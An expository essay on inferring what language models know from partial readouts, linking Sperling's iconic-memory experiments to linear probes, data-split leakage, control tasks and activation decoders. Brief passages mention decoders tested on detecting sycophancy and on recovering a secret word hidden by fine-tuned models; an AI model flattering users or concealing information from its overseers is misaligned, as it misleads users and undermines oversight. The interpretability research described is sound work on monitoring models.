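# Evaluating what a language model knows from partial probes of its internal representations

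## Partial reports in human memory research and in language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Doing this well requires many facts, such as the capital of France, the rules of chess, or the name of someone who appeared three pages earlier. Nobody can list everything a model knows. Researchers ask it questions one at a time, or they save the numbers it computes while processing text and test them for one property at a time. Each measurement covers a small part of what the model may know, so any statement about the whole is an inference.

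Psychologists met the same difficulty in studying human vision. People who see an array of letters for a fraction of a second often insist that they saw more than they can report afterwards. Asking them to report every letter cannot test this, because they cannot report letters they have already forgotten. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) instead asked for only part of the array, which he chose at random and specified after the letters had gone. Psychologists call such an answer a partial report, and an attempt to report every letter a whole report. The instruction that selects the part is the cue. Sperling compared the method to a school examination, in which a short test can show roughly how much a student knows, provided the student does not learn the questions too far in advance.

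### Sperling's experiment

Sperling showed five observers cards of symbols for a twentieth of a second each. The fullest cards had twelve letters and digits in three rows of four. When asked to report the whole card, the observers put an average of about 4.3 symbols in their correct places, and this average hardly changed between cards with six, eight or twelve symbols. On smaller cards, it also made little difference whether the exposure lasted 15 milliseconds or 500. Sperling attributed the limit to immediate memory and considered it constant for each person, ranging from about 3.8 symbols for one observer to 5.2 for another.

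In the partial-report trials, a tone sounded as the light went off. A high tone cued the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row, in random order. *Perception and Iconic Memory* (Phillips, 2011) gives the average report as about 3.04 of the four symbols in the cued row. Since the observers could not tell beforehand which row they would need, Sperling treated each report as a random sample of what they had available and multiplied by the three rows. This gave about 9.1 symbols, roughly double the number in the whole report. He called this a lower bound because slightly better conditions might always draw out more.

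The advantage shrinks as the tone is delayed. When the tone came just before the card, observers got 82% of the cued row right, which corresponds to 9.8 of the twelve symbols. When it came one second after the card disappeared, they got 38%, or about 4.6 symbols, and partial report was hardly better than whole report. Sperling called a period of about one second critical. Later writers mostly say the advantage ends at a delay of around 300 milliseconds, and Phillips uses that figure.

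Two of Sperling's other results receive less attention but matter just as much to anyone who wants to generalise from partial reports. In one experiment, the tone signalled participants to report "only the letters" or "only the numbers" on a card instead of a row. The advantage of partial report almost vanished, with an estimate only 0.2 symbols above the whole report. Cues by position had revealed a large store on very similar cards, so someone who had tried only the category cue would have wrongly concluded that there was no surplus to find.

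In another experiment, observers saw two rows of four letters. They got 90% of the cued row right when they had to write only that row, but 69% when they had to write the other row afterwards. Expecting to make a second report lowered their accuracy on the first by 21 percentage points.

One of Sperling's observers also tried to anticipate the cue. He told Sperling that at delays beyond 150 milliseconds he stopped attending equally to both rows and began to bet on one. When an observer does this, the score depends on the bet as well as on memory. This man's errors split 19 to 21 between the rows at short delays and 4 to 26 at long delays.

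### What adding up the rows assumes

Multiplying by three is innocent as long as the result is only a summary of many trials. It becomes a stronger claim when someone reads it as the number of letters that an observer had on a single trial. Write $x_r(c)$ for the number of letters from row $r$ that the observer has when tone $c$ sounds. Sperling's experiment yields the three values in which the tone matches the row, and their sum is

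$$x_{\text{top}}(\text{high}) + x_{\text{middle}}(\text{medium}) + x_{\text{bottom}}(\text{low}) \approx 9.1.$$

On any one trial, though, only one tone sounds. If it was the high one, the number of letters the observer had on that trial is

$$x_{\text{top}}(\text{high}) + x_{\text{middle}}(\text{high}) + x_{\text{bottom}}(\text{high}),$$

and the experiment gives no measurement of the last two terms. To put 9.1 in place of this second sum, one has to suppose that the tone makes no difference to what is there.

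Phillips finds two assumptions in the usual argument from Sperling's data to a rich visual experience. The first is the supposition that whatever a person experienced under one cue, they would also have experienced had the experimenter cued a different row. This is a version of cue independence, the more general assumption that what someone reports under one cue would have been present under another. The second, which Phillips accepts, is that people who report seeing a particular letter did consciously see it.

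Phillips challenges cue independence, the assumption that the tone doesn't change what the observer saw. Most philosophers who used the experiment thought this too obvious to defend, because the tone sounds after the letters have gone. Phillips argues that later events often change the perception of earlier ones. In backward masking, for example, a shape that is plainly visible on its own can disappear from view if a second shape appears beside it shortly afterwards. The effect is usually strongest when the second shape follows by 50 to 100 milliseconds, but in one experiment he cites it peaked at about 600 milliseconds. A sound can also change how people see an earlier event. Two dots that move towards each other, meet and separate may look as if they pass through each other or as if they bounce. A sound at the moment they meet makes people more likely to see a bounce, even if it comes 150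 milliseconds late. Psychologists call such effects postdictive, and Sperling's tone falls within the same span of time.

Phillips therefore offers another explanation, that the tone may help determine which letters the observer sees distinctly. After a high tone, the observer would see three letters from the top row distinctly and one or two from the rest of the card; after a low tone, three from the bottom row and one or two others. Nobody would see more than four or five distinct letters on any trial, yet the results for the three rows would still add up to nine. Phillips does not claim to have shown that this happens, only that Sperling's data fit this explanation as well as they fit the richer one. This means the data do not justify adding the rows together to conclude that the observer sees nine distinct letters on a single trial.

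One part of Sperling's conclusion survives the objection. The tone carries no information about which letters were shown, so if an observer can name three letters from whichever row it picks out, information about the letters in all the rows must have lasted somewhere in the nervous system until the tone sounded. Phillips accepts this. Sperling had written that "more is seen than can be remembered", but Phillips prefers a phrase from the psychologist Max Coltheart, "more is stored than can be retrieved", because information stored before the tone cannot depend on it, whereas a conscious experience may still be forming when the tone sounds.

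### The case for the richer reading

The best-known defender of the stronger conclusion is the philosopher Ned Block. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he holds that conscious perception has a larger capacity than the system that makes perceptions available for report and reasoning. He estimates the capacity of conscious perception at about 3.5 letters per row, or 10.5 of the twelve. He does not say that any of these letters is impossible to report. The observer could have reported any of them, even though most must go unreported on a given trial, just as any ticket holder could win a lottery that not everyone can win.

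Block argues largely by elimination. Both sides agree that the brain holds specific information about roughly ten letters before the tone. If that information is not conscious, the observer must have been conscious of something vaguer at that moment, such as a grid of letter-like shapes that were no letters in particular, while also having a detailed unconscious image. Block finds it hard to understand what the vague experience would be like, and he sees no independent evidence for the unconscious image. In the one direct test he could find of unconscious memory over several seconds, people judged the tilt of a pattern they said they had not seen, and they were right slightly more than 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Observers in the letter experiments also keep saying that they saw all the letters.

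In other experiments, the cue comes much later. A group at the University of Amsterdam showed people eight small rectangles, some upright and some lying flat, and later asked whether one of them had turned. People could keep track of about seven of the eight when the cue came one second after the display had gone, and five when it came at four seconds. Without such a cue, when they had to rely on ordinary working memory, they could keep track of four.

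Phillips concedes that postdiction does not plausibly work over delays of a second or more. For the Amsterdam results, he questions the other assumption, about reports. Participants pressed a button for "changed" or "same" rather than naming what they had seen, and unconscious information might influence that choice. *No watershed for overflow* (Phillips, 2016) then addresses the argument by elimination. Peripheral vision seems to provide everyday examples of vague content, and Block himself had argued in 1983 that an image need not be definite in every respect. The weak result on unconscious memory came from a pattern shown for 17 milliseconds and immediately masked. The Amsterdam displays lasted 250 or 500 milliseconds and were not masked, so they should leave a stronger trace, conscious or not.

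Block calls the matter "still open". Phillips points out that both sides accept that people store detailed representations of the whole array, and vaguer memories of the rows they weren't asked about. They disagree only over which of these representations make up conscious experience.

The most recent large test goes somewhat against Block. In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) showed 101 people a ring of letters for a quarter of a second, then asked where a particular letter had been. The question came either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the ring disappeared. The experimenters kept adjusting the number of letters so that everyone was right about half the time at both delays. People could handle more letters at the short delay, which agrees with Sperling's and other earlier results on how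 much information is stored. But their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well at the short delay than at the long one. Comay and colleagues conclude that people have less conscious access to the larger, short-lived store. That follows only if people's ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones is a good measure of consciousness, which a defender of overflow may well deny.

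### Tokens, layers, probes and cues

A researcher studying a language model can directly examine the representations between the stimulus and the report, which Sperling could not do with his human subjects.

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of processing stages called layers. The layers carry information from one position in the text to another through attention. As Gong (2026) describes it in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, the current position gives every earlier position a score, the model turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and it then takes the weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. Each layer adds its result to a running vector for that position. The vector $h$ at a given layer and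 token position is an internal state, or activation. A model with dozens of layers computes dozens of these vectors for every token it reads, and none of them appears in the text it writes.

At the end of the stack the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would come next. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

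The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. An answer in words is a very narrow readout because it shows only the chosen tokens, not the full table of scores from which the model picked each one.

Researchers widen the view with probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression that they train on saved internal states to predict some property, for instance whether the sentence the model has just read is true. The commonest kind computes

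$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from examples for which the researcher already knows the answer. A cue, for a model, is the question, hint or instruction that selects which part of its knowledge it is to report. Cues and probes work in different ways. A cue is part of the text, so the model computes with it, and whether it can disturb the states that someone wants to measure depends on where in the text it stands, since attention only looks backwards. A probe works on a saved copy of the state and leaves the model's run as it was.

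Gong's experiment shows how much a model's answer can differ from what a probe finds inside the model. He gave 15 models, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, a test from human memory research called the N-back task. The model reads a stream of letters and has to mark each one as a match if it is the same as the letter N places earlier. The hard cases are lures, which are letters that occurred recently but at the wrong distance, such as three places back when N is two. Gong measured how well a score separates matches from lures using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

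The score for the model's own answers was the difference between the log-probabilities it gave to "match" and "no match". With N set at two, the median AUROC across the models was 0.63, not far above guessing. A probe on the same models' internal states reached a median of 1.00 at the best of nine depths. Among lures that the models had wrongly marked as matches, the probe identified a median of 95% as lures. Before the first layer, the probe did no better than chance, as expected, because the vector there holds only the current letter. The layers had therefore added the information that the probe used at later depths.

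This is similar to the gap between Sperling's whole and partial reports, except that Sperling compared two reports by the same person, while Gong compared a model's answers with the output of a separate probe trained on labelled examples. Gong's result establishes that the information is in the model's states and that a simple calculation can extract it. It does not establish whether the model itself could ever have used it in an answer.

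### Three senses of "knows"

To say that a model knows a fact can mean that the fact is stored in its weights, the numbers learned in training that stay the same whatever text the model later reads. A model that has stored the capital of France still has it stored while writing a poem about frogs. Nobody can read the weights as a list of facts, so claims about storage rest on what the model does when some text calls for the fact.

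Saying that a model knows a fact can also mean that it can retrieve the fact, perhaps with help. Since Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), psychologists have distinguished available knowledge, which a person can produce given the right hint, from accessible knowledge, which the person can produce without one. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word that means the belief that countries should conduct their international relations independently, without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When offered four words, it picked the correct one, "unilateralism", in every order they tried. When told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in 20 samples out of 20. It never did so in 20 new attempts without the letter, or in attempts with a wrong letter.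 Whether the model counts as knowing this word therefore depends on whether the test includes a hint. Separate controls are needed to determine how much of such a success comes from the model and how much from the hint.

In the remaining sense, a model knows something when that thing is active in its internal states at this moment, whether or not it affects the next word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, had to think about a given concept while writing an unrelated sentence. The concept was present in the model's internal states at above-baseline levels, but had faded back to baseline by the final layer. Anthropic has also built a tool for reading such contents, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that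 makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. Applied to one internal state, it gives a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The list covers what the model could talk about if asked, in addition to what it is saying.

The three senses do not always coincide, since most of what the weights store is inactive at any given moment, and much of what is active was never in the weights. In Gong's task, for example, the place where a letter last occurred comes only from the text in front of the model. Failing to find a fact in one internal state is therefore poor evidence that the weights don't store it. If a model answers correctly after a hint, the fact was within reach, but it may not have been active before the hint.

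### Four inferences from partial readouts

People draw several kinds of conclusion about the whole from readouts like these, and each kind needs an assumption of its own.

- An average: a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, so it knows about 80% of the subject. This needs the questions to be a fair sample of the subject.
- A total: a model reports some facts under one cue and other facts under another, so it held all of them at once. This needs cue independence.
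- A joint claim: a model reports one fact in one run and a second fact in another run, so it can use the two together. This needs the facts not to get in each other's way, as the two rows did for Sperling's observers when they had to write both.
- A pooled verdict: five probes agree that a statement is true, so it is almost certainly true. This needs conditional independence of errors, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one probe's mistakes say nothing about another's.

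## Building a probe and checking that it reads the model

A high score on test data shows that a probe can predict a label from a model's internal states, but not how it does so. The probe may have memorised which names go with which labels, or it may rely on cues visible in the text itself. Most of the work in building a probe is ruling out these explanations.

### From a property to a fitted probe

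The researcher starts with a property that has a definite answer for every example, such as "this statement is true" or "the model will answer this question correctly". The same truth labels work for every model, but to label whether a model will answer correctly, the researcher has to collect and mark that model's own answers.

The next choice is which token and layer to read the state from. If the last word of a statement decides whether it is true, the probe needs the state at that word or later, because attention carries no information back from later words to earlier ones. The best layer varies with the task. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) retrained a well-known truth probe from Azaria and Mitchell (2023). On short factual statements, using the 32-layer model Llama 2-7b, the probe was right 83% of the time at layer 16 and 73% at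 the last layer. On sentences written by another model, OPT-6.7b, the last layer did better, at 64% compared with 56% at the middle layer. The 2023 paper did not specify which token the probe read, so Servedio and colleagues had to check the code, which used the last one.

Researchers who probe several layers should choose among them using validation data separate from the test set, because the highest of thirty test scores is partly due to luck.

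Each labelled example is then a pair: a state $h_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. A linear probe turns the state into a probability $p_i$ by the logistic formula of the previous section, and fitting it means finding the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Some restraint of this kind is necessary because an internal state usually contains thousands of numbers, and a linear probe on a state of $d$ numbers can perfectly fit almost any set of $d+1$ examples, whatever their labels. Accuracy on the training examples therefore means very little.

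### Splitting the data

Accuracy on held-out examples can also mislead if they resemble the training examples in the wrong way. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten questions about each of 200 people and trains a probe to predict which ones it will get right. The model gets nine of the ten questions right for half of the people and one right for the other half. A probe that only recognises names could then predict about 90% of the results correctly on held-out questions about people in its training set.

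If the researcher divides the 2,000 questions at random, nearly everyone in the test set also appears in the training set. The probe gives each name the label it mostly had in training, and it is right on about 90% of the test questions. If the researcher instead assigns each person to only one set, every name in the test set is new to the probe, and accuracy falls to 50%. The probe and the model are the same in both cases, so the 40-point difference comes from how the data was split.

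Sentence templates and relations can leak in the same way. Servedio and colleagues point out that a statement about an element's standard state can only end in "solid", "liquid" or "gas". Most elements are solid, so if the false statements are made by swapping in a different state, a statement ending in "solid" is usually true. A probe trained on this template can exploit the pattern without any information about the element.

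The remedy is to hold out whole entities, whole templates and whole relations, but this leaves much of the data unused. With 100 entities and ten relations there are 1,000 statements. Training on 80 entities and eight relations uses 640 of them, and testing on the other 20 entities and two relations uses 40. The researcher has to leave out the remaining 320, because each pairs a training entity with a test relation or a test entity with a training relation. Azaria and Mitchell left out less data by holding out one topic at a time, training on five topics and testing on the sixth.

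### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a direct test for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For comparison they invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can only do well by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as

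$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In the example of the 200 people, the researcher would toss a coin for each person and use the result as the label for all ten questions about that person. If the questions were divided at random, the name-recognising probe would score 100% on these labels and 90% on the real ones, a selectivity of minus ten points. This negative selectivity would reveal the problem even to a researcher who had not noticed the leak.

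Each word or person must keep the same random label throughout the control task. If the researcher shuffles the labels over individual questions instead, even a probe that memorizes all its training examples scores at chance on new questions, and the comparison detects little beyond duplicated examples. Splitting the data by person also brings accuracy on the control task down to chance, because the random labels of people in the training set carry no information about people in the test set. A strict split and a control task therefore both guard against memorization. Neither helps if the probe has learned a rule that also holds for new people but that anyone could apply to the text without the model.

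### Baselines from the text and from other models

A researcher can test how well a probe could do from the text alone by training the same kind of classifier on another representation of the same sentences. Servedio and colleagues did this with BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018. The classifier on BERT reached 54% on the statements where the probe on Llama 2-7b had reached 83%, so word choice explains little of that result. But BERT also has far less factual knowledge than Llama, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the states of any capable model would have worked as well as Llama's.

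Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this for a different property, whether a model is about to answer a question correctly. They gave the same questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and saved the states at the last token of the question, before any answer. For each target model they trained a self-probe on its own states and peer probes on the other models' states. All of these probes had to predict whether the target would be right. A further baseline used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but does not answer questions. Their measure was the gap

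$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best external}} .$$

On three sets of factual questions, the gap was about 0.02 for Gemma and between −0.012 and 0.002 for the other two models. On two sets of maths problems, no self-probe beat the best external one. So a self-probe's good score on an ordinary test set is no evidence that it uses anything specific to the model, since it may just be measuring how hard the question is. When Ashuach and colleagues cut the questions down to their names and nouns, those words still accounted for a substantial part of the predictive performance on the factual sets.

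The peer baseline can also hide a self-probe's advantage, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Llama's states contain a sign that Llama is about to fail, that sign will usually predict Gemma's failure as well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the already trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, self-probes led in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034, but had no significant lead in maths. The factual lead appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from each model retrieving its own stored facts. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, had a significant lead on two of the three factual datasets.

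These leads are small. The paper describes them as about 5%, meaning the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closed. These percentages imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the contested questions, little better than guessing. The peer probes also had a handicap, because on these questions a sign that the peer would succeed pointed to the wrong label. That handicap exists only if the peer's states hold private information about the peer, so the result still supports the existence of such information, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone would gain by using it.

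### Truth, plausibility and recall

A probe's labels reflect how the researcher sorted the examples, and the two groups may differ in several ways. The statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data included "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and most of the false ones came from random substitutions, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. A language model is unlikely to write such sentences. A probe might separate them from true statements because they are odd, and then fail on the mistakes that models do make.

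Servedio and colleagues built two harder datasets. For the first, they replaced one value in a true statement with every possible alternative and used the model under study to score how predictable each version was. They kept only false versions that scored nearly as predictable as the true one, or more so. They also dropped any fact whose true version was not among the most predictable tenth, because the model had probably not learned it. On these statements, the layer-16 probe for Llama 2-7b was 74% accurate when trained on the old data and 77% when trained on the new. Odd wording therefore explains some of the original 83% accuracy, but not most of the probe's success. Accuracy for the probe trained on the new data ranged from 63% on animals to 93% on cities.

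The other dataset used the model's own answers to trivia questions. The model answered each question ten times, GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and the dataset included only questions that the model got right about half the time. The probe's accuracy fell to 59%. These cases are unusually hard, since the model answers all of them inconsistently, and some of the marks may be wrong. But the design's great advantage is that it includes both right and wrong answers to the same question, so a probe cannot succeed by judging how hard the question is. Without that help, the probe's accuracy was not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

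One explanation, proposed by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, is that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, even if what it recalls is the wrong answer. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it recalls his strong and real association with that city. Asked about someone it has no information on, the model may also name a city, but only as a guess.

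To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. They then trained probes to tell correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were as follows.

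| What the classifier used | AUROC, correct answers against associated errors | AUROC, correct answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The predictor in the last row is how often people look up the subject on Wikipedia, which uses nothing from inside the model. It predicts unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, so much of what those probes detect may be how familiar the subject is. Lookup frequency does not help predict associated errors.

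Part of this result follows from the sorting method, which selects associated errors because they resemble correct answers in one respect. Cheang and colleagues reply that the resemblance extends to other measurements, such as how strongly the model represents the subject in its early layers. A score of 0.69 is also better than guessing, so the states do carry some information about these errors. Associated errors made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least-viewed subjects and 14% of those about the most-viewed. But about 84% of its errors in this dataset were unassociated, so a probe could score well on a random sample of errors while missing the confident mistakes about famous people. A test set should therefore contain both kinds of error, with a separate score for each.

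### Decoders that answer in ordinary language

A linear probe tests for one property, and every new property needs new labels. Researchers have therefore built decoders, which are language models that take a saved internal state and a plain-language question about it, then write an answer. This completely solves one of the problems in Sperling's experiment, because the state is frozen and a researcher can ask a hundred questions about it without altering it. However, the decoder's answers may also draw on its own knowledge. If a researcher gives it a state from a sentence about France and asks for the currency, "the euro" may come from the state, or the decoder may have picked up only the word "France" and supplied the rest itself.

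*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first posted September 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts the state into an ordinary language model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, first trains the decoder on questions and answers about internal states. Llama 3.1 8B served as both target and decoder. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations of decoders, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the input text and the question but no internal states. The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the states, and had a language model answer from the rebuilt text. On most of the six tasks, this did about as well as LIT. A decoder could therefore score well on such questions by recovering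 the text and answering from general knowledge, an explanation that later papers call text inversion.

Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food and country of origin, to separate the two sources of knowledge. The decoder had not been trained on any information about these people. When the names and all the attributes were made up, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts. In another version, they assigned real foods and countries to people at random, against the usual associations of their names. The decoder's answers then matched those associations better than they matched the facts the target had learned.

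They also reversed the arrangement, training the decoder but not the target on the invented people. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. LIT was right between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But even a guess among invented foods has to draw on the decoder's own training, because the target was never trained on those foods.

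The zero scores are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the decoder did not use the information in the states or that the states held little of that information in usable form. When Li and colleagues ran a linear probe on a larger set of invented people, it scored only 18% to 38%.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied with a decoder trained on about a million varied examples. They rebuilt the version of the test with randomly assigned attributes and asked open-ended questions about 100 invented people. An untrained decoder was right about 5% of the time. The full training raised this to about 14% for three open models, and the decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Since the input contained only a name and the decoder had never learned about these people, the improvement must come from the states. The improvement is modest, given that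 the target models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their decoder often guesses wrongly and tends to answer even when its confidence is low.

Other researchers have had difficulty using these decoders. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes answers too vague to be wrong, confidently invented details when the researchers pressed for specifics, and many apparent successes that text inversion could explain. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the poor scores to the scoring method. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original decoder was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". Its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" still separated the cases with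 an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues accept that the decoders still often make things up, and recommend asking the same question several times. In a test where the decoder had to name a secret word, 47% of single answers were right. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94%, but excluded about four fifths of the cases.

Another approach trains the decoder without questions. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one copy of Claude describes a state in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the better the description scores. This needs no labels, but it rewards any wording that helps the second copy, true or not. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had another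 language model check the claims in such descriptions against the source text. In the four decoders that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. When the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a decoder that the researchers had trained themselves gave three other names. Yet a reader who saw only the descriptions could correctly answer simple questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, 79% to 86% of the time. An unsupported claim may still be true, since it might describe something the model was computing that the text never mentions. But the invented names show that some claims are plain errors, and a reader cannot tell from the description alone which claims to trust.

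The most convincing control keeps the text the same and changes the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes four base models, each with three fine-tuned copies that each conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The researchers gave all three copies the same prompt and read their states with the base model's unchanged decoder. The descriptions contained the right secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Because the text and decoder were the same for all three copies, neither text inversion nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain the differences between the descriptions, which had to come from the states.

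When the aim is only to recover what the text said, it may be better to reconstruct the text explicitly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) rebuild the text from an internal state, then have a separate, frozen model answer questions about it. This recovered the gist of passages up to 17 percentage points better than the strongest rival method, and a researcher can read the rebuilt text to check where an answer came from. Linear probes remain hard to beat for a single well-defined property. Bauer and colleagues gave their decoder extra training on a set of narrow tasks, but it consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes. They recommend decoders for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, when a researcher does not yet know which property to label.

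## Comparing internal probes with the model's own answers

Once a probe has passed these checks, researchers usually compare it with the model's own answers. If the probe does better, they often conclude that the model knows more than its answers show. To make the comparison, they need a common scale, because a probe can score any number of candidate answers while a model normally generates one. They also have to decide what counts as the model's answer, and most of the disagreement over hidden knowledge is about this choice.

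### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a scale that works for both. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With $A$ for the correct answers, $W$ for the wrong ones and $S(q,a)$ for the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, the measure is

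$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The score can come from the model's output or from a probe. $K$ is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't inflate it.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so both names are correct. The scores below are invented.

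| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | no | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| George Eliot | yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Charlotte Brontë | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Thomas Hardy | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mary Ann Evans | yes | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. Output probability ranks George Eliot above Brontë and Hardy, and Mary Ann Evans above none of the wrong answers, so $K$ is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe's scores rank George Eliot above all three wrong answers and Mary Ann Evans above two, so $K$ is 5/6, or 0.83.

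Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. External scores may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may use any of its intermediate computations.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. The researchers added the reference answer if it was missing. Their probe was a linear classifier, trained on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions. They compared it with three output scores: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for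 length, and P(True), which is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a candidate answer is correct.

The probe had the highest average $K$ in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, a gap equivalent to 0.70 against 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B it was 12.5%. P(True) was always the best output score, and Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) worked well for that model.

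For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe scored it above every wrong candidate. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random score puts one right answer above $n$ wrong ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the questions about spouses, where the models gave more than 200 different answers per question on average, but it could matter where there were only a few candidates.

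One of the paper's examples shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, apparently because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet when asked whether that answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98. It gave the same probability for the wrong answer "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct candidates, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, but its highest score was only 0.465. That doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a researcher using the probe with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

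Answering each question with the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 gave a small practical gain, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because a better internal score than their probe may exist. But a better output score may also exist, which would narrow the measured gap. Their definition requires the probe to beat all output scores. They tried three, and unlike the probe, none of them was trained on labelled examples.

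### The ladder of access

What counts as the model's output depends on how much of it a researcher can see. There are four levels of access:

1. The sampled answer, meaning the words that the model writes.
2. The answer's probability, meaning how likely the model was to write each candidate. For a yes-no question, this comes down to the margin between two logits, $m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$.
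3. The full logits, which include scores for thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with the question.
4. The internal states at every layer and position.

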